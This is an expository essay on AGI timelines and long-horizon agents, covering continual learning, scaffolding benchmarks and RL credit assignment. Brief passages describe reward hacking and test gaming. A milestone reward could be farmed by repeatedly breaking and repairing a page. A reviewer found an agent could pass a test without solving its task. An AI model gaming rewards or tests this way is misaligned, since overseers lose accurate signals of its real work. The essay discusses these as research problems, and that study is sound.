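LeCun wants to replace language models instead of adding to them. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system that predicts the world in an abstract form, leaving out details that nobody could predict. It scores the predicted outcomes and searches for the actions that lead to the best score. This resembles MuZero, but LeCun wants it to work in the physical world and to plan at several levels at once. People do this when they plan a trip, instead of planning it all as a series of muscle movements.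 Someone in a New York office who wants to be in Paris first decides to go to the airport and catch a plane, then to find a taxi to the airport, and then to stand up and walk to the street.

This is hierarchical planning, and LeCun's case depends on language models being unable to learn it. His separate argument, that their errors compound, is weaker. His group at Meta tested part of the design in V-JEPA 2, which it released in June 2025. After training on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, the network could plan a robot arm's movements in laboratories that weren't in its training data. However, it planned only about 16 seconds ahead, and for tasks that involved picking up an object and putting it somewhere else, the researchers had to supply the upper level of the plan by giving it pictures of the intermediate goals.

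For office work, language models already have crude versions of both things LeCun asks for. Agents in 2023 could break a goal into a reasonable to-do list, and the chess network that Schultz and colleagues trained could write out the position after a move almost perfectly. LeCun's argument is stronger for robots than for remote jobs like work on the dental practice's website, because robots depend much more on the levels of a plan that are hard to put into words, such as how to move an arm. Hassabis rejects LeCun's conclusion altogether. He is sure that large models of the present kind will be a key component of AGI, and is unsure only whether they will be all of it.

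Both men could say that AI needs a new paradigm, but *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that the important question is how new it must be. Alexander pictures the history of language models as an evolutionary tree. A method that lets existing models keep learning would be a new twig on the latest branch, and developers could keep nearly everything they have built. LeCun's system would branch off before language models, so its developers would keep deep learning but replace much of what models now learn from text.

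### A missing part that nobody has named

Erdil starts from the premise that people are bad at foreseeing obstacles. In the 2023 debate that Habryka hosted, he said he had once considered the computation that evolution used to produce humans a solid upper limit on what AGI would need. He later realized that this ignored a selection effect, because people can ask the question only on a planet where evolution happened to succeed. The correction turned out to be unimportant, but he had missed it completely and saw no reason to trust that he wasn't missing something else.

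Erdil made the argument more concrete in a 2025 podcast with Barnett, *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. Barnett observed that AI had learned games, language and mathematical reasoning within about a decade, which left perhaps one or two major areas, such as acting as an agent. Erdil replied that computing power had grown about a billionfold over that decade. If it grew another thousandfold by 2030, that might be enough for AI to learn one more area, which might not be the one that matters most. He also expected new obstacles to appear as old ones were overcome, since this had happened before. The estimate is very rough, because someone who divided AI into ten areas instead of five would get a different answer.

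His evidence that agents lacked something basic included two puzzles by Colin Fraser. In one, exactly one of 16 numbered files contains a password, and if a file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. The password must be in file 16, because otherwise file 16 would be empty and so would all the others. In the other, the password is in one of ten files, finding it earns $3, and opening a file costs $1. A full search costs $5.50 on average, so the best choice is not to play. Models of the time opened files more or less at random in the first puzzle and played the second at a loss.

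These failures can't be due to a lack of memory, since each puzzle fits in a paragraph. But puzzles this small are easy to train for, so a later model could solve them and still have the underlying weakness.

Erdil doesn't say what is missing, so no single advance can refute him, but he did say what would change his mind. He would move substantially towards Cotra's dates if an AI system trained on platform games and visual novels could become decent at its first shooting game within an hour of play. Continual learning would have impressed him less. Kokotajlo proposed a scenario in which, at one step, a model keeps training on the work of its many customers and keeps getting better. Erdil said that seeing the scenario reach this step would raise his probability of AGI by 2027 from 15% to 30%.

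Erdil has since moved to earlier dates and shifted his emphasis to the cost of running AI systems. In a 2025 essay, he gave a median of about 20 years for the automation of all remote work, half his original figure, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years. He wrote that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the research reports that agents write. He expected this advantage to shrink further on long and messy tasks. AI systems would then need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people they replaced, and he thought the world might be able to afford that in about 20 years. If he is right, the timing depends largely on hardware, and a new idea would speed up automation only by making agents cheaper to run.

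His work at Mechanize fits his expectation that engineers will remove the defects gradually. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports that the company is making simulated workplaces where agents can practise, starting with software development.

### Skills that don't transfer

Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, thinks that a language model can solve little beyond the problems whose solutions appear in its training data and close variants of them. It may therefore do one task very well and fail at another so similar that any person who could do the first could do the second. He argues that people overestimate how far models generalise because they have a poor idea of what the training data contains.

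Long projects expose this weakness because they become less like anything in the training data as they go on. On its first day, the dental website looks like thousands of others. Two months later, it reflects dozens of decisions about this practice's telephone bookings, elderly patients and shared appointment slots, and the next decision has to fit all of them. Ruthenis describes the ability this requires as staying on target across "long inferential distances".

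His last premise is that current training won't produce this ability. He had expected models that reason at length to learn a compact procedure that would let them reason productively for any length of time. In the comments, he explained that he thought each new model could instead reason productively for somewhat longer, but still only up to a fixed limit, and that extending this limit would become steeply more expensive. A commenter who expected much faster progress agreed that staying on track was the key ability, but disagreed with him about whether models had been getting better at it.

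Ruthenis also argued that if language models had any seed of general agency, the simplest AutoGPT setup of early 2023 would have brought it out. This is the weakest part of his case, because the METR tests that Aschenbrenner cited suggest that a crude setup can leave much of a model's ability unused.

Later results count against some of what Ruthenis wrote. He said in early 2025 that software agents broke down once a program became complex enough. A 2026 Redwood Research post reported that AI systems could often complete massive software tasks, and its author nearly doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. So a program's size alone doesn't make agents fail. But those tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas, and Ruthenis had expected RL to produce reliable tools for fixed kinds of work. Success at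 long, unfamiliar projects without an automatic check would be much stronger evidence against his view. He also acknowledged that if AI systems solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might be wrong.

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis supports the few-breakthroughs view. He thinks that few insights remain to be found and gives a rough guess of 5 to 15 years for finding them. The solution might be an entirely new approach or only a slight change to the design of language models.

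### Whether each missing ability needs its own idea

Hassabis lists four missing abilities but expects only one or two breakthroughs, so he evidently doesn't think each needs its own. Three of the four are ways of retaining what matters. An agent that could permanently learn the practice's rules would have less need for a large context window or an elaborate memory, and an agent with an excellent memory might have less need to change its weights.

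A list can also undercount the problems, because one item can include several. Continual learning, for example, requires an agent to decide which parts of its work are worth learning from, change its weights without damaging what it already knows, and find out whether the change was an improvement.

AI researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski argued about this in July 2025 in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Benson-Tilsen holds a version of the many-innovations view. He thinks that a powerful mind requires many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an immense search, and that people have found few. He also suspects that language models lack something deeper than any item on the usual lists. He says a child works out what a chair is largely on her own and then attaches the word to it, whereas a language model gets its concepts from what people have written.

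Someone who attended an earlier discussion between Demski and Benson-Tilsen compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole. Demski could propose a fix for each defect that Benson-Tilsen named, but he ought to expect further defects that nobody had named yet. Demski answered that developers can try again whenever they fail, so they can keep fixing defects. He added that they needn't fix every defect themselves, because AI systems that are good enough at research could take over.

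Unlimited attempts make eventual success more likely, but it may still take a long time. If the defects are found one at a time and each takes two years to fix, ten of them take twenty years. Demski's second answer avoids this delay only if the abilities needed for AI research arrive early.

He had better evidence on whether poor learning is a fundamental defect. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on about as much language as a child encounters. By changing the network and training on the same text repeatedly, they produced models roughly as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which was trained on far more text. This suggests that language models need less data than developers usually give them. But GPT-2 was a weak model, and learning a language from little text doesn't show that a model could learn a job from a few weeks' experience.

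Demski acknowledged that the question is unsettled. His median date for superintelligence was decades away when he had recently talked with Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away when he had recently talked with Kokotajlo.

### Why models stop learning

Continual learning is the innovation people most often say is needed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that many researchers consider its absence a major obstacle to general-purpose AI, and some consider it the biggest. Developers adjust a model's weights in large batches before release, and the weights don't change when a user later tells the model that it did a good job.

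One reason is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have known about since the 1980s. A neural network stores what it knows across weights that many facts and skills share, so a change that improves one can damage others. Suppose training takes a small step of size η to reduce the error on new material. The error on old material then changes by approximately

−η (g_old · g_new),

where each g is a gradient, the direction in the space of weights in which that error rises fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and the old error goes up. During pretraining this does little lasting harm, because developers mix all subjects together and later examples soon correct the damage. A model that trained only on the dental practice's records for three months would get no such correction. It might learn that appointments last 40 minutes and begin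 to say so about every other business.

People avoid much of this problem, possibly because the brain has two systems for learning. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes slowly, much as an artificial network does. Language models have no functional equivalent of the hippocampus.

There are practical reasons too. A developer can serve millions of users with one set of weights, and separate weights for each employer would cost more to store and run. A model that changes every day may also stop behaving as it did when its developer tested it for safety. And a model learns little from experience at work if nobody can say which results were good.

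### Whether a longer context could replace learning

A model can also learn from its context window, without changing its weights. If the receptionist's rules are in the window, the model can follow them immediately, without risk to anything it has already learned. For a job that generates little new information, this may be all the learning an agent needs.

By Aschenbrenner's conversion, a million tokens correspond to about four working weeks of human thought. Six months of thought would take about 6 million tokens, not counting the files, messages and test results that the agent reads. Context windows could grow that much, or the agent could keep summaries in files.

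The harder problem is using all that text well. Details of a particular workplace depend on one another, and pretraining can't have covered them. Someone who has worked at the practice for a year has turned her days there into habits and a sense of what tends to go wrong, so she can make a decision without consulting a record of every past day. An agent with fixed weights has to recover such lessons from the text each time, and it will miss the ones nobody wrote down.

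### Attempts to change the weights safely

Researchers have tried for years to limit forgetting. A 2017 DeepMind paper, co-written by Hassabis, described a method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Developers can also mix old training data with the new, which works but means repeating part of the old training with every update.

More recent methods try to make updates small or let the model help design them. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them, with RL rewarding the notes that helped most. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passages correctly without the passages in view, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. But when it studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

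Lin and colleagues addressed the forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their network has a large set of memory slots, and training changes only the slots that the new facts use far more than other text does. Ordinary training on the new facts cut the model's score on unrelated questions by 89%, while their method cut it by 11% and the model learned just as much.

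*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a January 2026 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues, describes a method for teaching a model skills as well as facts. They show the model an example of a task in its context window, then train it to behave the same way without the example. Because the model is its own teacher, the update stays close to what it already does. A single model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

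These results suggest that engineers can reduce catastrophic forgetting step by step. However, the experiments used facts, demonstrations and short tasks, and someone had already chosen what the model should learn. An agent at the dental practice would have to choose for itself, from months of messages with few useful lessons.

Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that a technique for changing the model over time "has not been cracked yet". He described Google's Personal Intelligence, which lets its assistant draw on a user's data, as only a first step. He thinks DeepMind did the best earlier work, since AlphaZero kept building on what it had already learned. But he added that games are much easier than the real world, and the same techniques might not carry over.

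### Patel's case and Amodei's reply

Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known case that the lack of continual learning is the main bottleneck. In a June 2025 essay, he asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student makes one attempt and leaves, and the next gets notes on what the last one did wrong. Nobody learns to play, however good the notes are. Patel thinks people are valuable at work mostly because they build up context, study their own failures and make small improvements, and that a language model can't do this over months.

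The comparison is fairest for skills that are hard to describe. Nobody can learn finger movements from a written note, but an agent can learn that way that half of the patients are over eighty. The disadvantage of fixed weights therefore depends on how much of a job people can put into words, which nobody has measured.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also pointed out that laboratories were paying for RL environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If models won't soon learn on the job, he argued, then AGI "is not imminent". If they will, this training is pointless, just as people don't need to rehearse every program they might one day have to use.

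But the training could be worthwhile in either case. A laboratory that teaches a model Excel once can use the result in millions of copies, whereas a company has to train each new employee separately. The training might also help produce a model that learns new programs quickly, as Barnett and colleagues expect from training in thousands of varied environments. Patel's second conclusion is sound only if AGI requires learning on the job.

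Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disputed that premise when he spoke to Patel in February 2026. He thought what models learn in pretraining and RL, plus what they can pick up from a context of a million tokens or more, might take them most or all of the way. He regarded longer contexts as an engineering problem. He also said there was a good chance of solving continual learning itself within a year or two. His company sells these models, so he has reason to be optimistic, but his first claim is testable. If it is right, an agent with fixed weights should improve nearly as much by its sixth month at a workplace as a person would.

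Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually. He compares it to learning from examples in the context window, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still improving five years later. He predicted that laboratories would release something they called continual learning in 2026. He thought this would be real progress, but that learning on the job as well as a person does might take another 5 to 10 years. Someone counting innovations could therefore count the first release as one breakthrough, or count the long series of improvements needed to make it useful.

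## What scaffolding has contributed

Agents have to rely on scaffolding for memory until models can keep learning after release. Both scaffolds and models have improved since AutoGPT, so it is hard to tell how much each has contributed to progress on long tasks.

### How a scaffold supports a long task

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, divides a scaffold into three procedures. One selects the model's input, another carries out the model's actions and updates the record of the work, and the third determines when the run ends.

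For the dental practice's website, a modern scaffold might first prompt the model to split the job into subgoals, such as storing appointments, letting patients book and sending reminders, with a test for each. The model then works on one subgoal at a time by calling tools. A tool call is text in a fixed format that the software recognises and executes, such as a request to run the booking tests.

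After some hours the context window is nearly full. The scaffold then prompts the model to summarise its work and replaces the full history with the summary, a step engineers call compaction. Since a summary can leave out something important, the model also writes key facts and decisions to files, and reads them at the start of each new session. When a subgoal seems finished, a second model checks the work against the receptionist's requirements. The second model can be a fresh copy of the first. It starts without the first copy's reasoning, so it is less likely to accept a mistaken assumption.

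| Part of the scaffold | Ability it supports | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| List of subgoals | Planning | Choose good subgoals and notice when they are wrong |
| Tools | Carrying out the plan, seeing errors | Pick the right action and interpret the result |
| Compaction | Keeping track of state within a session | Judge what will matter later |
| Notes in files | Keeping track across sessions, using late feedback | Write down the lesson and apply it |
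| Reviewer | Noticing mistakes | Tell a serious fault from a harmless one |

*HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these parts with GPT-4 Turbo on five kinds of simulated task, such as changing a car tyre. An ordinary agent kept its whole history in the context window. The HiAgent agent set itself subgoals, replaced the detailed record of each with a summary once it had reached it, and could retrieve the details later. The average success rate rose from 21% to 42%. In a further comparison, the complete method gained 50 percentage points, and setting subgoals without hiding the old details gained 30. Runs were at most 30 steps long, so the clutter of old steps probably did more harm than lack of space.

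### Same model, different scaffolds

Researchers measure a scaffold's contribution by running one model in several scaffolds, and a model's contribution by running several models in one scaffold, always on the same tasks. Running every model in every scaffold also shows whether some pairs work unusually well together.

Changing the scaffold made a very large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that an agent has to figure out without instructions. The score depends on how few actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves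 the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and compacts long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is at least 36 points at every setting. Astra did almost equally well regardless of effort setting when its earlier reasoning was preserved. It also used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on games it solved in both harnesses.

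An earlier OpenAI experiment suggests why. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games when the harness discarded its private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score to 38.3%, because the model no longer had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra show the same effect. Sol with both changes still scored well below Astra without them, although the two scores come from different sets of games.

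Other scaffolds have made almost no difference. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent gain in models' practical abilities came from Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds of Anthropic and OpenAI. On this view, METR's time horizons did not capture the gain because METR used its own scaffolds.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared the time horizons of two models, each run in two scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model give advice, propose actions and rate the proposals. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four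 times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

Agents do METR's tasks alone, whereas people usually watch and correct Claude Code as it works. The post could therefore be right that these products made programmers more productive, even if they didn't help models complete longer tasks unaided.

The results from ARC-AGI-3 and METR are consistent if scaffolding matters most when something essential is missing. Removing an agent's record of its own reasoning hurts performance a lot, but adding longer instructions and better editing tools to a loop that already works may help little. ARC Prize (2026) reported that one prize-winning entry in a 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest did best with all its extra components switched off.

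Many of the smaller differences between scaffolds may be noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of this kind ran each combination of model and scaffold only once or twice. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points on 15 customer-service tasks, but chance variation on so few tasks was about 13 points. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models that revised their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 gained 2.8 points on average, which is less than the standard deviation of 4 points across ten runs of a single unchanged scaffold.

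### Same scaffold, different models

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable leading models. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, twice each. The weakest scaffold had no compaction, retries or checks, while the strongest had all three and could return to an earlier state. Models scored 8.5 to 13 points higher in the strongest scaffold than in the weakest. Within one scaffold, the best and worst models differed by 2.5 to 5 points.

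But Zhang and colleagues picked models that already had similar scores and designed very different scaffolds. Their grid is good evidence that a fair comparison of similar models has to control for the scaffold, but it can't show how much scaffolding contributed to progress from one generation of models to the next.

A more useful comparison keeps the scaffold and replaces the model with a newer one. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects several such results on programming tasks. In one scaffold, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the success rate from 49.0% to 73.2%. In another, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.5 raised it from 52.8% to 76.8%. The older GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, but Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6% in all three scaffolds listed for them. So switching to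 the newer models added about 24 points, while the choice of scaffold changed the strongest models' scores by about 4. Some of the 24 points may not reflect real skill, since Chen and colleagues cite evidence that weak tests and leaked solutions inflate scores on this kind of benchmark.

Scaffolding does not always matter less for stronger models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that it would, then ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, by 28 points, more than it changed the scores of the two weaker Anthropic models. The gap for Opus 4.7 falls to 14 points when runs affected by a software fault are included. Different web tools may also explain part of it, since the simple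 loop did not have the same ones as the two scaffolds that planned in advance. For GPT-5.5, the gap between scaffolds was only 6 points.

Across a wider range of models, the model matters much more than the scaffold. In *ShellBench* (2026), which covers everyday tasks, success rates ranged from 15.1% to 65.3% across 59 combinations of model and scaffold. A scaffold typically moved a model's score only 1.4 to 4.7 points from that model's average. The largest shifts were with the Claude Code scaffold, where OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its average.

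### Subgoals in the scaffold and in training

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) uses subgoals in both places. Its benchmark, WebArena-Lite, has 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a map and a code-hosting service. For the three models analysed, between 42% and 49% of failures came from getting stuck midway and repeating the same actions.

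In one scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro works from a checklist of subgoals. At each step it reviews its actions and the screen, judges which subgoals it has reached, and plans towards the next. This raised its success rate from 23.0% to 32.1%, a gain of about 15 tasks. The rate rose from 30% to 50% on the code-hosting site, but the agent completed one task fewer than before on the discussion forum.

They also trained Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. In ordinary RL on these tasks, the reward r arrives only at the end. Wang and colleagues trained a second network to estimate P, the fraction of the task that the agent has completed, from the subgoals reached in successful runs. They then changed the reward for each step to

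r′ = r + α(P_after − P_before),

where α sets how much progress counts. An action that brings the agent closer to its goal now earns something immediately, so the training algorithm doesn't have to work out from a single final result which actions helped.

Gemma's success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%, a far larger gain than Gemini's, but most of it didn't come from subgoals. Training on demonstrations alone brought Gemma to 30.9%, and an earlier RL method without subgoal rewards brought it to 35.1%. The subgoal method therefore beat the best existing method by about 8 points, close to the 9 points that subgoals added to Gemini through scaffolding. Gemma also started much lower, which left more room for improvement.

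Runs that reached more of the subgoals were more likely to succeed, but about 40% of the successful runs in one check had skipped at least one. An agent that had to complete every subgoal would sometimes miss a better route.

### Ten days on one research task

In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Salesforce researchers (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describe a much longer task, in which an agent spent ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result. The result was that RL collapses if a model trains on attempts by a version of itself that is too old, and that a mathematical correction prevents the collapse.

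The agent kept its memory in layered files, covering time scales from a single tool call to the goal for the whole week. Each file had a size limit and summarised the layer below. A timer started the main session at intervals. The session read the files, applied prewritten rules, decided what to do and saved the new state, which the software required before the session could end. It never read more than 40 lines of any log, and left the rest to cheaper sessions that reported back. If their work failed review twice, it went to a more capable model, and eventually to a person.

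The main session woke 211 times and lost its context 47 times, or about once every four hours over the eight timed days. Each time, it resumed work from the files. The notes in them also changed what the agent did later. Early on, a session that was monitoring a training run stopped before the run had finished, which could leave expensive hardware idle. A rule against this was added to the instructions for every later session. After the problem happened again, the rule was turned into an automatic guard, and the problem didn't recur.

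Reviewers with no access to the earlier conversation checked the plans and results 30 times and found seven critical problems. One reviewer noticed that an agent could pass a planned test without solving the task. The campaign reproduced both the collapse and the correction with models of two sizes. A person checked in once a day, and the agent referred 25 matters to them over the ten days.

Nijkamp and colleagues attribute the system's ability to keep going without forgetting to the scaffold rather than the model, but they report no run with a simpler scaffold or a weaker model to test this. A 2023 model with the same files might have written poor summaries and lost track of the project on the first day. They call the campaign an existence proof, which is fair for a single case reported by the people who built the system. It shows that notes in files can keep a project going through dozens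 of memory losses, but not how often this works.

The task was also easier to steer than most ten-day projects, because the agent had a specific result to look for and each experiment gave a measurable outcome.

### Whether scaffolding can supply agency

Software can keep restarting a model until the job is done, so some people who follow AI forecasting consider agency trivially easy to add. The Salesforce campaign is evidence that scaffolding can make agents persistent. But the agents of 2023 were persistent too, and many of them spent their time repeating the same failed subtask.

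METR's comparison of scaffolds describes failures that have more to do with judgement. In one run, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan in Claude Code and found only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, but submitted it instead of going back. METR suggests that the model may have been reluctant to untick items on its to-do list, in which case the scaffold's planning aid would have made things worse. In several other runs, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times, and it used up most of its queries on a script that didn't print the answers.

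Scaffolding can supply some judgement. In the Salesforce campaign, every experiment began with a written rule for when to abandon it, and independent reviewers caught serious errors. But a model or a person had to write a sensible rule and recognise each error.

Zhang and colleagues consider the scaffold more important, arguing that a better model makes fewer mistakes but that the response to a mistake depends on the scaffold and doesn't improve with the model. METR's results are hard to reconcile with this. ReAct has no special mechanism for recovering from mistakes, yet Opus 4.5 did as well with it as with Claude Code. In a simple loop, the model reads the error message and decides what to do, so a better model can recover better.

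### Dividing the credit

Suppose a laboratory trains a model to keep good notes, and then tests an old and a new model with and without a notes file. These success rates are invented:

| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 25% |
| New model, trained to use notes | 20% | 60% |

Together, the notes file and the training added 40 points. If the notes file came first, it added 5 points and the training added 35. If the training came first, the training added nothing and the notes file added all 40. Neither division is more correct, because most of the gain requires both. One advance then depends on another, as the many-innovations view predicts, even though both use familiar techniques.

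The same problem affects the ARC-AGI-3 results. OpenAI explains that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations compacted, as in its products. A harness that removes these features therefore tests the model under conditions that were uncommon in its training. The 36-point gap at Astra's highest effort setting partly reflects what the Provider Adapter supplies and partly how much training made the model rely on it. Training a model to work from its own written notes might have narrowed the gap.

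Models have also begun to write parts of their own scaffolding. In another test, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, and the model wrote programs to read the board, search for moves and check its predictions against what happened. In 2023, human programmers built such tools. A comparison that changes only the scaffold people provide would count these programs as the model's contribution.

Chen and colleagues list separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's among the field's main unsolved measurement problems. A laboratory could learn more by training copies of one pretrained model in different scaffolds and then swapping the scaffolds, but none of these comparisons did that.

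## What training has contributed

The effect of training is easiest to see on problems that a model can solve without tools or memory files, because the scaffold contributes little to the result. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which it had trained with RL to write long, effective chains of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 scored among the top 500 US students on a qualifying exam for the USA Math Olympiad. The model's results kept improving with more RL and with more time to think. OpenAI kept most of the method secret, but four months later DeepSeek published an account of its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

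### Learning from checkable answers

DeepSeek began with a pretrained model and problems whose answers a program can check. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes simple rules that rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer or working code, and for keeping its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek used no human-written reasoning at this stage.

The algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. In its simplest form, each attempt has an advantage

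A = r − r̄,

where r is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward of the group. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and is right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so A is +0.75 for the right attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones. The algorithm then makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If attempts that include a check of the arithmetic succeed more often, the model learns to check its arithmetic, though nobody has shown it how.

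The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the stages that DeepSeek used to produce a better model:

1. The model imitated thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. RL on reasoning problems followed, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. The model imitated the best of its own answers, along with other material such as good writing.
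4. A second round of RL made it more helpful and less harmful.

In the last stage, a neural network that predicts people's preferences scored some of the answers. According to the survey, this was feasible only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

### One reward for a thousand actions

The same algorithm can train agents. An attempt then includes commands and messages as well as reasoning, and the algorithm skips text returned by tools because the model didn't write it. All of the model's own text in an attempt gets the same advantage, as Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) explain in *Environments as Scaffold*.

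Reinforcing or discouraging every action according to the final result works well enough on short problems. But an agent might take a thousand actions to deliver the dental practice's website. If the website works, training reinforces all thousand equally, including the ones that broke the calendar and then repaired it. If the website fails, training discourages the good decisions along with the one that ruined it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

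Mistakes in assigning credit to individual choices cancel out, but only over many runs. Suppose the final score is the sum of n equally important choices that don't affect one another. Each choice then explains only 1/n of the variation in the score, and the number of runs needed to tell whether it helped grows in proportion to n. A task with a thousand choices therefore needs about a thousand times as many runs as a task with one, and each run is also much longer. This is one reason to expect training on long tasks to require a lot of compute, as in Cotra's horizon-length hypothesis.

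Hard tasks can also leave the algorithm with nothing to learn from. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts, there is an 85% chance that they all fail. Every attempt then has the average reward, so every advantage is zero.

### Milestones and richer feedback

One remedy is to reward milestones, such as the first time a patient can book a visit on a test version of the website, so that the agent learns something even from runs that fail later. But if the agent earns a point whenever the booking tests start to pass, it can collect unlimited points by repeatedly breaking and repairing the page. Rewarding the change in estimated progress, as in the subgoal study of web agents, removes this loophole because breaking the page loses as many points as repairing it gains. The total progress reward for a run then depends only on where the agent started and finished. This method still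 needs a good estimate of progress, which is difficult to get for a project whose value becomes clear only months later.

Another remedy is to make the environment's responses more informative during training. Yuan and colleagues did this in SciWorld, a text-based world where agents carry out simple science experiments. Some of the added hints suggested what to do next, such as entering the laboratory to look for materials. Others described the situation more fully. For example, after reporting that a wire was connected, the environment could add that one end of the circuit still had no power. Suggestions helped most early in training, and fuller descriptions helped most later. All tests were run without hints.

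A model with 4 billion parameters solved 3.9% of the SciWorld tasks before training, 28.9% after ordinary RL and 34.4% after RL with hints. Most of the gain came from ordinary RL. Hints added an average of 2.8 points across six combinations of model and algorithm on SciWorld and a second benchmark. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best point in each training run.

Hints also lowered one model's score from 41% to 34% on tasks where the user had left out necessary information, possibly because the model had learned to follow cues instead of questioning the request. An agent with this habit might build the whole booking system without asking how long an appointment lasts.

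### Training on pieces of a long task

An agent can take more than 12 hours to reproduce a machine-learning paper. Waiting for a final score is therefore slow, and the record of the work is too long for the context window. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) dealt with both problems by training a 106-billion-parameter agent on parts of the work.

The training data came from thousands of long runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, filtered for quality and cut into overlapping pieces. Each piece began with the task and the agent's reading of the paper, so the model always had the context that explained the steps it was imitating. Reinforcement learning came next, with time limits of two, four and finally six hours. When time ran out, a language model scored the code against a detailed rubric, which gave unfinished work partial credit.

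The team tested the agent on PaperBench, a set of 20 papers to reproduce. Training the agent to imitate the split-up runs raised its average score from 38.6% to 55.9% and its average number of turns from 115 to 733. RL then raised the score to 57.3%, 58.7% and 62.6% as the time limit grew. Each longer limit also came with more training, so these scores don't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the extra training.

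Claude itself scored 69.8%. Most of KLong's improvement came from imitating an agent that was already better at the task, and a frontier laboratory has no such agent to imitate.

### Formal planning as a test

Problems from classical planning, an older branch of AI, are an unusually clear test of whether language models can plan. Each problem specifies a starting state, a goal, and the available actions with their conditions and effects, so a program can check any proposed plan exactly. In Blocksworld, for example, the goal is to rearrange blocks into particular stacks, and a block can move only if nothing is on top of it.

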